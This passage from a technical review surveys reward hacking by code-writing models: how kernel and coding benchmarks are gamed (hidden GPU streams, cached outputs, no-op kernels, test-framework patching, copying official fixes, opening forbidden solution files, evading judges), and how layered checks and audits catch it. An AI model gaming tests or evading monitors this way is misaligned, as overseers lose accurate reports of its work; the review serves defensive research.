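A stream is a queue of work for the GPU. The benchmark's timer measures only one stream, so it doesn't count work that the submission sends to another, even though the answer is ready when the harness reads it. In one case, the first run computed the answer and left it in the output buffer, and the timed repeats then did no work. This happened because one software library did not account for a stream that another had created. An honest programmer could make the same mistake, so some cases of this kind may be accidents.

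A single timing is noisy, so the harness repeats the same calculation 50 times in each of three trials. A submission can exploit this repetition by caching the first answer and returning it in later runs. The harness moves the inputs to new addresses before each run so that a submission can't recognise them by their location. The copies still contain the same numbers, so the team relies on the judge to find caching that recognises inputs by their content.

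### A limit on plausible speed

SOL-ExecBench also calculates the shortest time in which the hardware could do the work:

*T*(min) = max(operations / peak calculation rate, bytes moved / memory bandwidth).

If *T*(kernel) is the measured time and *T*(base) is the time of an already optimised baseline, the score is

*S* = 1 / (1 + (*T*(kernel) − *T*(min)) / (*T*(base) − *T*(min))).

Suppose the minimum time is 50 microseconds and the baseline takes 100. A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5. A reported time of 40 microseconds is below the minimum, so the team investigates it. An exploit that reports 60 microseconds scores 0.83 and isn't flagged, because an honest kernel could be that fast. Because the minimum depends only on tensor shapes, a legitimate kernel can beat it when the structure of the data allows less work. A time below the minimum therefore doesn't prove exploitation.

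Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for users of the code-optimising system AlphaEvolve, suggests a cruder test, warning that code which finishes in microseconds has probably hard-coded its answer. This test would not suit kernels, since the theoretical minimum runtime for one SOL-ExecBench problem is only 60 microseconds. The guide also recommends running the code twice on the same input and requiring identical outputs, which would reject legitimate kernels whose threads add numbers in a varying order.

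### What the judge contributed

Lin and colleagues count rejections by class of exploit, not by the check that caught them, though their list of defences partly shows which checks were responsible. The judge is the only defence they list against one rare class, in which a submission hides work by running it in parallel through PyTorch's compiler, and one of several against cached output. These two classes account for at most 96 of the 589 rejections. But the judge reads every submission first, so it may also have rejected many that the runtime checks would have caught later.

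Some submissions contained precompiled machine code, so the judge had no source code to read. A gate that relies on a judge to catch some exploits should therefore reject submissions that the judge can't read.

Lin and colleagues don't report how many legitimate kernels the checks rejected, but they acknowledge that the ban on extra streams may leave submissions unable to reproduce the compiled programs used as baselines. They accept this because large language model kernels usually gain little from several streams.

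### Kernels included only for show

*Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (Tehrani, Emara and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Makora trained GPT-5 to write Triton kernels. In the exploits it lists, the model avoids writing a useful kernel. PyTorch's own operations do all or most of the work, so the output is still correct.

Two checks look for this. The first, static reachability analysis, starts at the program's entry point and collects every name that appears in the code there. It then does the same inside each function with one of those names, until it finds no new ones. If none of the names belongs to a custom kernel, the program gets zero reward. In the second check, GPT-5 judges the programs that pass.

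The last column below gives the verdict that the reachability rule implies, since the paper has no results for each type.

| Type of exploit | What the program does | Reachability analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline kernel | Calls the PyTorch operation directly | Rejects, unless the program also uses another kernel |
| Forgotten kernel | Defines a kernel but never uses it | Rejects, unless the program also uses another kernel |
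| Ghost optimisation | Puts the kernel in a branch that never runs | Passes |
| Identity kernel | Uses the kernel only to copy a finished result | Passes |
| No-op kernel | Uses the kernel to add zero or multiply by one | Passes |
| Unused output | Runs the kernel and discards its result | Passes |

Tehrani and colleagues write that reachability analysis ensures the program launches a kernel. But the analysis follows names without running the code, so a kernel in a branch that never runs still counts as reachable. The judge therefore has to catch at least four of the six types.

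The judge's prompt lists the known types of exploit and adds a label for unknown ones. Without that label, a judge that noticed a timing exploit would have no suitable category for it. The paper doesn't report how often or how accurately the judge used the label. The judge and the policy are both GPT-5 models, so they may miss the same problems.

The reward limits how much an undetected exploit can gain. A correct kernel that runs *v* times as fast as PyTorch's compiled version earns

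σ(1 + *v* − 1.8), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᶻ).

A kernel that matches the compiled version's speed earns a reward of 0.55, one that is twice as fast earns 0.77, and one with a false 374-fold speedup earns almost exactly 1.

Training raised the share of correct kernels from 43.7% to 77.0%. That figure depends on a test with a fixed tolerance of 0.001, which an all-zero output can pass on long softmax rows. The paper does not report how many exploits were caught or include a separate audit, so some of the improvement could come from undetected exploits.

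### Earlier rules and more detailed feedback

*Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella et al., 2025) describes an earlier, simpler pipeline, used for the first model trained to write CUDA kernels over several rounds of reinforcement-learning feedback. The pipeline checked the answer's format and applied fixed rules to detect exploits, then compiled the kernel, ran it, compared its output and timed it. The team wrote the rules after studying the model's failures, which included copying the reference instead of writing a kernel. Such rules, like KernelBench's static detector, cover only the exploits that someone has already noticed.

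Kevin's reward for a correct kernel was 0.3 plus its speedup, with no upper limit. A false speedup of 374 would therefore earn 374.3, compared with 1.3 for a correct kernel that only matched PyTorch.

When Baronio and colleagues tried the same training on a weaker 7-billion-parameter model, the model exploited the reward and failed to learn. They switched to a 32-billion-parameter model that could already write some correct kernels. This fits the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, in which exploits took hold only on problems where honest attempts rarely succeeded.

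*MusaCoder* (2026) describes a verifier that sorts results into compilation failures, runtime errors, wrong outputs, cheating and valid timings. The policy receives the result as feedback during training. A separate label for cheating lets a developer reward a caught exploit less than an honest failure, which *Audit Where Hacks Pay* found necessary in its experiments.

Detailed feedback can also help a policy evade the checks. Makora's evaluation tool explains why it flagged a kernel and how to avoid the problem. Tehrani and colleagues gave the model this tool only after training, so their results don't show how a policy would respond to such explanations during training.

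### Rules that select cases for a judge

Fixed rules can be broad if a judge makes the final decision. *FrogNano* (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to audit a small coding agent from Microsoft Research. The audit covered 2,499 records of the agent trying to resolve issues in real software projects. The rules searched for signs such as edits to test files and commands that read the project's history, and flagged 546 records. Three language models then voted on whether each flagged record showed attempted exploitation, and confirmed 31 of them (5.7%).

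The judges had to separate honest from dishonest uses of the same command. An agent may use it to read an older version of the code and learn when a bug appeared, which is ordinary debugging, or to retrieve a later version that contains the official fix. The judges were therefore instructed to compare the date of the retrieved version with that of the agent's starting point, and to support every positive verdict with a quotation. They were also warned that most candidates were false alarms.

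The grader adds another layer of protection by replacing any file that has a hidden test version with that version before it scores the work. The agent's edits to other test files remain and can affect the score. Most confirmed attempts weakened a test that the grader then replaced, so they gained nothing. Kim and colleagues report that no exploit succeeded, but their appendix presents one record as a confirmed, effective exploit that received full reward. The rules had flagged that record for retrieving the official fix, and replacing test files can't stop an agent from copying an answer it has found.

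The paper's rates also conflict. The 31 confirmed cases are 1.2% of the records, but other passages give 2.5% and 3.07%.

None of the judges read the 1,953 records that the rules didn't select. If 1% of those contained an exploit, the audit missed about 20 cases, compared with the 31 it found. The team's instructions also count an ambiguous case as clean, because they treat a false alarm as worse than an abstention. That may suit an audit, but a training gate with the same rule would reward every exploit that the judge found ambiguous.

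### Copying that no test can detect

ProgramBench tests whether an agent can rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy that the agent can run but not read. The rules forbid using the internet, copying the original, or wrapping it in new code. Neither output comparisons nor equivalence proofs can enforce these rules, because a copy behaves the same as the original.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, used ProgramBench to study what agents lose when they replace a long working history with a summary. Their exploit detector first runs a pattern search on the submitted files for the original project's copyright line, its exact filenames and precompiled programs. It also looks for commands that access the internet and for suspicious language in the agent's record. Claude Sonnet 5 then judges every run, even if the search found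 nothing, and must answer "no" unless it can cite a specific file, command or quotation.

Every run therefore reaches the judge, unlike in the FrogNano audit. But the judge receives only a list of files and the search results, not the full source code. If an agent copied a function from memory into a file with a new name, the judge might have no evidence of it.

The judge flagged 96 runs as breaking the rules, and the team located the first violation in the logs for 80 of them. The other 16 verdicts may still be right, because some of the evidence may be in the submitted files. One author labelled 110 summaries by hand to validate a different judge, which checked whether agents' summaries still contained the rules. The paper reports no such validation for the exploit judge.

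Salle and colleagues then rescored runs from ProgramBench and a second benchmark, giving zero to any that broke the rules. Under the original scoring, scores stayed within 0.07 of the task average however many times the agent had summarised its history. After rescoring, runs with at least 32 summaries scored 0.28 below average, a difference the original scores had hidden. Longer runs have more summaries, so the result doesn't show that summarising caused the violations.

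### A rule with three conditions

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) studies whether agents that have learned to exploit tests can spread the behaviour to agents that read their work. It counts exploits without a judge.

The team ran every submission through two evaluators. The weak one uses a standard Python testing framework, which loads files that the submission supplies. The strict one runs only the solution, in an isolated process, and compares the text of its answers with what is expected. A detector also searches the code for three known mechanisms: ending the tests early with a success status, returning an object that counts as equal to anything, and changing how the framework reports failures.

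For a submission *s*, let *D*(*s*) be the set of known mechanisms in its code. Let *W*(*s*) and *T*(*s*) be 1 if it passes the weak and strict evaluators respectively, and 0 if it fails. The submission counts as a confirmed exploit if

*D*(*s*) ≠ ∅, *W*(*s*) = 1 and *T*(*s*) = 0.

The following cases show what each condition excludes.

| Submission | Known mechanism | Weak evaluator | Strict evaluator | Counted? |
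|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong program with an exploit that works | Yes | Passes | Fails | Yes |
| Correct program that the strict evaluator fails for an unrelated reason | No | Passes | Fails | No |
| Wrong program with an exploit that never runs | Yes | Fails | Fails | No |
| Correct program with unnecessary exploit code | Yes | Passes | Passes | No |
| Wrong program with a new kind of exploit | No | Passes | Fails | No |
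| Program that stores the test answers | No | Passes | Passes | No |

The rule requires a program to pass the weak evaluator, which excludes attempts that earned no reward, and to fail the strict evaluator, which excludes programs that solve the task anyway. It also requires a known exploit mechanism, so that legitimate programs aren't flagged because of errors in the strict evaluator.

The last two rows are real exploits that the rule misses. Programs with stored answers pass both evaluators because both use the same test inputs. Hu and colleagues found that such programs accounted for most of the strict passes by two of their trained models, so their counts are best read as a lower limit on exploitation.

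The team manually checked a random sample of 400 submissions that the rule had counted, and all were exploits, so the share of false alarms is probably below 0.75%. The sample covered only two of the three mechanisms, and the team did not check submissions that the rule had excluded.

The rule is useful for measurement, but a training gate should use the strict evaluator alone. The gate would then also withhold reward from the new kind of exploit in the table, though it would reject the correct program in the second row.

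### How accepted exploits spread

An exploit that passes every check can influence later attempts. After reading ten submissions that an exploiting agent had got past the weak evaluator, Claude Opus 4.7 produced confirmed exploits in 84.9% of its own submissions. GPT-5.5 did so in 0.4%, so models differ greatly in how readily they copy such behaviour.

Kernel pipelines often reuse earlier solutions in this way. Lin and colleagues show each new group of agents the valid submissions from earlier rounds. Makora's search tool also retrieves earlier kernels and is more likely to choose those with high speedups. An undetected timing exploit would probably have one of the highest speedups, so the tool would tend to retrieve it.

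Hu and colleagues also tested language models as a final check on submissions. These verifiers blocked most exploits, but most of the verifiers accepted more exploits when shown that the submission had passed the weak evaluator. A judge in a layered gate should therefore not receive the verdicts of earlier checks. Even the verifiers that accepted almost no exploits rejected some genuine solutions.

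### What the reports count

The table includes the audit in KernelBench-Verified, where two judges read kernels that had already passed the hidden tests.

| Source | Exploits reported | Evidence on false rejects | Contribution of each layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 589 of about 4,060 submissions | None | Counts by class of exploit only |
| Tehrani and colleagues | No count | None | None |
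| Kim and colleagues | 31 of 2,499 records | Judges cleared or left undecided 515 rule matches, but nobody measured the judges' own errors | Separate counts for rules and judges |
| Salle and colleagues | 96 runs | None for the exploit judge | None |
| Hu and colleagues | Rates for each model and mechanism | No false alarms in 400 checked cases, and separate tests of verifiers | Separate pass rates for the weak and strict evaluators |
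| Zhang and colleagues | 4 upheld flags among 453 kernels | 2 of the 6 joint flags overruled | Separate results for hidden tests and judges |

A count of what each layer rejected can still misrepresent its value. Suppose a judge and a runtime check would each catch the same 80 exploits out of 100. The log shows 80 rejections for whichever runs first and none for the other, even though the pipeline would still catch all 80 with either one removed. To measure what a check adds, a developer has to run every check on every submission, as EvilGenie did with its judges, hidden tests and file checks.

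Shah and Shrestha give more attention to false rejects. Their verifier applies 12 tests to each kernel, and they confirmed that it accepts a kernel of their own, which they had checked separately in 64-bit arithmetic. They also varied the thresholds and manually reviewed a sample of disputed cases. Accepting one known-good kernel shows that the verifier doesn't reject everything, but not how often it rejects honest work. The verifier also agreed with KernelBench's own correctness code 98.5% of the time, but this is weaker evidence because the two could share the same errors.

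### No published results for all three kinds of check

No published work appears to report results from running an equivalence proof, numerical tests and a judge on the same submissions. SOL-ExecBench, Makora's pipeline and KernelBench-Verified combine numerical tests with judges but include no proofs. LARK combines a proof with a numerical screen but has no judge to detect exploitation.

Other proof systems leave the same gap. Zhang, Nie and colleagues describe ProofWright, in which language-model agents annotate CUDA kernels for the VerCors verification tool. ProofWright proves memory and thread safety, but it proves equivalence only for kernels that act on each element separately. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) combines Lean with VerCors and covers floating-point arithmetic. It identifies faulty kernels that pass both conventional tests and proofs based on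 real numbers or integers.

The value of adding a proof depends on which exploits the other checks miss. A proof should help catch faults like those in the hinge loss and NetVLAD kernels, which passed KernelBench-Verified's numerical tests. In SOL-ExecBench, a proof over the real numbers would probably miss the four largest classes of exploit, which make up 95% of the rejections. A proof that covered rounding could catch the precision downgrades, which make up 44% of the rejections, but not the timing, stream and caching exploits.

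## Testing the gate itself

Pipeline logs record the work that the checks rejected, but they don't identify exploits that passed. To find such exploits before training starts, a developer can deliberately submit wrong work and record what the gate accepts.

### Generated and malformed answers

Fuzzing tests software with large numbers of automatically generated inputs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies it to checkers for mathematical answers, short Python functions and tool calls (structured requests that a model uses to operate other software).

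Ray's program starts from tasks with known answers and generates variants of each one. A variant might state two contradictory answers, omit a required field, or print the expected result instead of returning it. A checker with planted bugs and a stricter checker then grade every variant. If the first accepts a variant that the second rejects, the developer has a probable bug to examine.

The buggy checkers accepted 83% of wrong mathematical answers, 87% of wrong tool calls and 56% of wrong programs, while the strict ones accepted none. Ray planted the bugs, so the high rates don't show how common such bugs are. The zeros are weak evidence too, because Ray wrote both the strict checkers and the variants. The tool-call and program tests also contained no correct answers, so a checker that rejected everything would have scored as well as the strict ones.

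Adding the repairs one at a time was more informative. Requiring a marked final answer cut false accepts in mathematics from 83% to 23%. Adding a check for contradictory answers made no difference, and a tighter numerical comparison then removed the remaining false accepts.

Ray also tested existing open-source tools. One, math-verify, accepted 10 of 60 answers that Ray's rules count as wrong, all because the right number appeared in the text without a marked final answer. A checker built on the algebra library SymPy accepted none of the 60. The SymPy checker could parse fewer answers (76% against 90%), which Ray presents as a trade-off, but both tools accepted all 40 correct answers, so the narrower format didn't lead to any wrong rejections here. A third tool rejected all 80 wrong tool calls only because it couldn't parse any of them. A developer should log such cases as refusals, or the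 tool will appear to detect every wrong call.

A simple search that learned only from the buggy checker's verdicts found an exploit within two tries in 94 of 100 mathematics trials. The search chose from a fixed set of templates, and Ray did not train a language model. A fuzzer covers only the kinds of mistake its author thought to generate.

### Corrupting the reference's output

A kernel outputs an array of numbers, which a program can corrupt directly. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) did this for 40 scientific computing tasks. The program corrupted the reference's correct outputs by scaling them, adding noise, shuffling rows, or replacing values with constants or NaNs, then submitted the 780 results to the real graders.

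Five graders accepted outputs they should have rejected. One checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it passed a table whose other important column contained only NaNs. Language models that tried to exploit the same tasks missed all five faults.

Corrupting outputs would have exposed the loose tolerance on KernelBench's long softmax rows, because an all-zero output passes there. It would not have exposed the ReLU kernel that returned its input, because it tests only the comparison, not the choice of inputs. To test the inputs, a developer has to alter the kernel itself, as LARK did with its mutants.

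### Auditing test suites

Rajan's main study used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks in which an agent repairs a reported bug in a real Python project. Each task has tests and a reference patch, the fix the project's developers adopted. Rajan audited 49 tasks from two of the benchmark's 12 projects.

An attacking model, Claude Sonnet 4, received the fault report, some of the tests and the start of the reference patch. It wrote up to three patches per task that were meant to pass the tests without fixing the fault. Rajan ran the patches, and on 14 tasks at least one passed. A second model then wrote 6 to 12 new inputs per task, and Rajan used them to check whether the passing patches behaved differently from the reference.

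This last check ruled out three of the 14 tasks, because the only patches that passed on them were the reference fix itself. That left 11 of 49 tasks (22.4%) on which a patch passed despite behaving differently from the reference fix. The paper's first version counted all 14 and reported 28.6%. Neither figure estimates the rate for the whole benchmark, because the 49 tasks were not a random sample.

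The rate also depends on the attacker. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it rose to an average of 57.8% over three runs, but fell to 32.0% when the model didn't receive the start of the reference patch, which a policy in training would not normally have. Some of the differing patches may also be valid alternatives. Counting only differences on inputs described in the fault report reduces the 57.8% to 21.8%.

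The same method can check patches that a test suite has already rewarded. Rajan examined 873 agent records from a public training set limited to patches that had passed their tests. In 19.4%, the patch behaved differently from the reference on a case described in the bug report, and a reviewing model judged 6.9% to be wrong fixes. No person labelled these cases, and two other model reviews gave a range of 6.4% to 10.5% for wrong fixes.

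Even an extensive clean-up can leave many tasks with faulty tests. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes an audit that led to the repair or removal of 480 of 731 tasks. Rajan then attacked 100 of the remaining tasks and found that the tests for 23 of them accepted a wrong patch. Attacks like these give a lower limit on the number of tasks with faulty tests, because a failed attack doesn't prove that a task's tests are sound.

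### New tests that reject correct work

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests for half of SWE-bench Verified's tasks. The new tests rejected 19.8% of patches that had previously passed, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the team inspected all 500 tasks before the main evaluation and found 53 whose new tests required behaviour specific to the reference patch. They revised or removed those tests, which might otherwise have rejected valid fixes.

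Rajan found that language models often write faulty repair tests. Of 105 tests that ran properly, 65 (61.9%) failed on the reference patch. A judge that assessed whether the new tests blocked the exploits was also unreliable. Rajan could check 61 of its favourable verdicts by running the tests, and only 31 were right. In one run, the judge classed seven tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

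The developer should therefore check that a repair test passes on the reference and fails on the exploit. A test that passes on the reference may still reject other correct solutions. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes a judge that writes both wrong patches and valid alternatives, then runs them through the scorer that training will use. The tests are too loose if the scorer accepts a wrong patch, and too strict if it rejects a valid alternative.

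### Planted exploits with exact records

A hack-verifiable environment contains planted exploits and a program that records any use of them. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) built one from 21 text games. They gave agents a mock file system that might contain the solution, source code with a usable bug, or, in two-player games, files that let them read or alter the opponent's instructions.

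Twelve models exploited the environment in 17.2% of runs, averaged over the four kinds of exploit. The rate was 34.8% for the bugs but only 3.8% for altering the opponent's instructions. Most models exploited harder games more often.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) applied the method to 89 command-line tasks. Each task had an added folder containing its solution and tests, with a note that agents should not explore it, and a file monitor recorded every access. Without a warning in the prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the planted files in 34.5% of tasks. A general warning against exploits lowered this to 15.9%, and an instruction not to open solution or test files lowered it to zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 47.7% to 59.8% with the general warning, and was still 16.3% when the prompt named the forbidden folder.

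Both teams used the records to compare agents, but a developer could also use them to test a judge. The judge would read each run without the monitor's log, and the developer would compare its verdicts with the log. This would measure false accepts on exploits that agents chose without being told to cheat, unlike many of the exploits in Terminal Wrench.

The log records exactly what a model accessed, but not why. In one run, Claude Opus 5 read the planted tests, told the user and offered to redo the task without them. The monitor counts that run as exploitation, although a judge might reasonably disagree. The monitor also misses every exploit that doesn't involve the planted files, so its rates are a lower limit.

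Planted exploits may also differ from those a policy invents. Of the four models also tested on ImpossibleBench, GLM-5.2 exploited the planted files most often but ImpossibleBench least often. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) compares the search for loopholes in historical regulations with the search for planted loopholes in artificial rules. Discoveries in the artificial rules levelled off early, whereas reinforcement learning kept finding new loopholes in the historical regulations after earlier ones had been closed. A gate that catches every planted exploit may therefore still miss exploits that emerge late in training.

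### Loops of attack and repair

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) automates both the search for exploits and the repairs. One model, the hacker, tries to get a high score without doing the task. If it succeeds, a second model, the fixer, edits the checker to block the exploit. A solver then submits honest work, and the loop keeps the edit only if that work passes. The loop stops when the hacker fails three times in a row or the budget runs out.

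Gemini 3 Flash played both hacker and fixer on 100 KernelBench tasks, and the fixers shared repairs to the checker between tasks. Stronger models then attacked the repaired checker on only one task, matrix multiplication, because all the tasks use the same checking code. Gemini 3.1 Pro's attacks had succeeded 76% of the time against the original checker, and Claude Opus 4.7's had succeeded 61% of the time. Both rates fell to zero against the repaired checker, as did the success rate of attacks based on 15 publicly known exploits.

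However, the final checker from the loop also rejected every honest kernel that the two stronger models had written. The team had used KernelBench's reference as the solver. That reference doesn't call the standard PyTorch function for loading custom CUDA code, so it still passed after the fixers disabled the function. The headline result depends on one more repair, made after the loop ended, which restored the honest pass rates to 98% and 92% while the attack rates stayed at zero.

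The zeros are less reassuring for two reasons. An attack counted as successful only if its reported speedup was at least 12 times, which would exclude exploits like the hinge loss kernel (8.3 times) and the cumulative product (4.3 times). The attackers also wrote their kernels once, without feedback from the repaired checker, whereas a policy in training receives a reward after every attempt.

The loop's stopping rule can also be misleading. When the hacker could not read the checker's code and the fixers did not share repairs, the loop stopped after two rounds because the hacker had found nothing more. Claude Opus 4.7 still succeeded in 61% of attacks, the same rate as with no repairs.

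### Repairs against stronger models

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) addresses several of these problems. Its system first moves the checker to a separate environment, which receives only the agent's output files. For kernels, it also measures time from outside the process that runs the submitted code. It then accepts a repair only if a reviewing model approves it, known honest solutions still pass, and a model can solve the task from scratch.

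GPT-5.6 Terra ran the loop on 53 KernelBench tasks, and three stronger models then attacked the results. Each cell gives the share of attempts that succeeded before and after the loop.

| Attacker | Attacks without access to the checker's code | Attacks with access | Honest attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5% → 0% | 95.6% → 62.9% | 95.6% → 96.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.1% → 0% | 98.1% → 81.1% | 98.7% → 98.1% |
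| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.9% → 1.9% | 64.2% → 44.0% | 92.5% → 90.6% |

The defences held against stronger models that could not read the checker's code, mostly because of isolation. Isolation had already cut the success rate of those attacks to between 0% and 3.1% before the loop made any repairs. Against attackers that could read the code, the loop helped but left most tasks exploitable. Claude Opus 5 succeeded at least once in three attempts on 88.7% of them.

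A policy in training falls between these two attackers. It usually can't read the checker, but it can learn about the checker from the rewards for thousands of attempts. Zeng and colleagues leave the use of their loop during training to future work.

One task shows why a single round of repair isn't enough. The hacker returned correct answers during the correctness check and zeros during timing, so the fixer added a check on the timed outputs. The hacker then computed the answer once and reused it, which worked because every timed run had the same input. The fixer then supplied a new input for each run. Three attacks failed after that, and the loop stopped.

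On a set of 102 command-line tasks, removing the three safeguards on repairs lowered Claude Opus 5's success rate at attacking the checker with access to the code from 63.1% to 57.5%, but it also lowered the model's success rate on honest attempts from 91.2% to 71.2%. A developer who measured only attacks would have chosen the checker without the safeguards, which was the worse of the two.

The loop costs only about $4.42 per KernelBench task in recorded model fees. It cannot repair a fault that leaves no evidence for the checker. For example, Zhong and colleagues describe a task that requires securely erasing a file, but secure erasure looks the same as ordinary deletion from inside the test environment.

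### A worked audit schedule

The following schedule synthesizes the evidence, but no team has tested it as a whole. It is for a gate with an exact checker, a numerical test and a judge, used in a training run of 400 steps with 256 attempts per step on 100 kernel tasks.

Before training, the developer should:

1. **Isolate the checker and the timer.** In Zeng and colleagues' experiment, this alone cut Claude Opus 5's success without access to the code from 93.1% to 3.1%.
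2. **Submit known wrong and known correct work to each layer.** The numerical test gets corrupted reference outputs, as in Rajan's study, the exact checker gets mutated kernels, and the judge gets recorded exploits without the agent's commentary. The correct work should include kernels that add in a different order from the reference, because *Arctic-SWE* shows how valid alternatives can reveal tests that are too strict.
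3. **Attack every task with the strongest model available, in three separate runs, and give it the gate's code.** Rajan's rate more than doubled with a stronger attacker, and access to the code exposed weaknesses that other attacks missed. The developer should confirm each exploit by running it on new inputs.
4. **Sample the untrained policy, with about 16 attempts per task.** These samples allow the developer to estimate exposure and selection error, which predicted trouble better than a checker's accuracy did.
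5. **Repair the gate and repeat steps 2 to 4.** Each repair must block the exploit, pass the known correct kernels and leave the task solvable, since unchecked repairs cost Claude Opus 5 a fifth of its honest successes.

The audits have to continue during training, because a policy can learn to evade a judge that was accurate at the start. When Wong and colleagues penalised exploits that a judge flagged, 29% of exploits included an explanation after the code, compared with 5% in unmonitored runs. These explanations were slightly more common where the judge was wrong.

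The starting rate of exploitation doesn't reliably show when to audit a training run. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs on coding problems and defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the attempts were exploits. Policies that exploited more at the start did not always reach onset sooner, and onset varied between repeated runs of the same recipe. A simulator fitted to ten runs of a smaller model predicted the median onset with an error of 11.3%. A developer could use such a forecast to add audits before the expected onset, but it covers only exploits that a detector already recognises.

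Every 20 steps, people should therefore review 60 randomly chosen kernels that passed the whole gate. If 5% of accepted kernels are exploits, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%.

They should also review 20 suspicious kernels, such as those from groups where few attempts passed, those with unusually high speedups, and those that the exact checker refused. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar practice in training a coding model, where judges investigated suspicious passes and inconsistent grades for nearly identical patches. The estimated exploitation rate should exclude this targeted sample, which would inflate it. Over the whole run, people would review 1,600 of the 102,400 attempts.

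The reviewers need a written definition of an exploit before they start, and should relabel earlier cases if that definition changes. In Zhang's audit of leaky test suites, the share of false accepts confirmed as wrong programs fell from 68.8% to 47.6% over successive versions of the definition.

The developer should stop the run if any of these conditions holds:

- **At least three of the 60 random kernels are exploits.** This would happen about 95% of the time at a true rate of 10%, and about 2% of the time at a true rate of 1%. Over 20 audits, a steady 1% rate would still trigger a stop about a third of the time.
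- **An independent check outside the reward declines at three audits in a row while the reward rises.** *EvalStop* (2026) describes a rule based on consecutive declines that wrongly stopped 1.5% of healthy runs, though only on simulated training curves.
- **The share of correct kernels falls below half its starting level.** Wong and colleagues treated this as a sign that a policy had degenerated under its monitor.

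Wong and colleagues also classed a policy as exploiting its reward once exploits outnumbered correct answers. Like the onset threshold in *SimHack*, that threshold is useful for describing a failed run but is far too high to use for deciding when to stop training.

After a stop, the developer should return to the last checkpoint with a clean audit, repair the gate and repeat the tests from step 2. Blocking only the discovered exploit before restarting would probably gain little time, since another exploit soon replaced it in Lyu and colleagues' simulated repairs.
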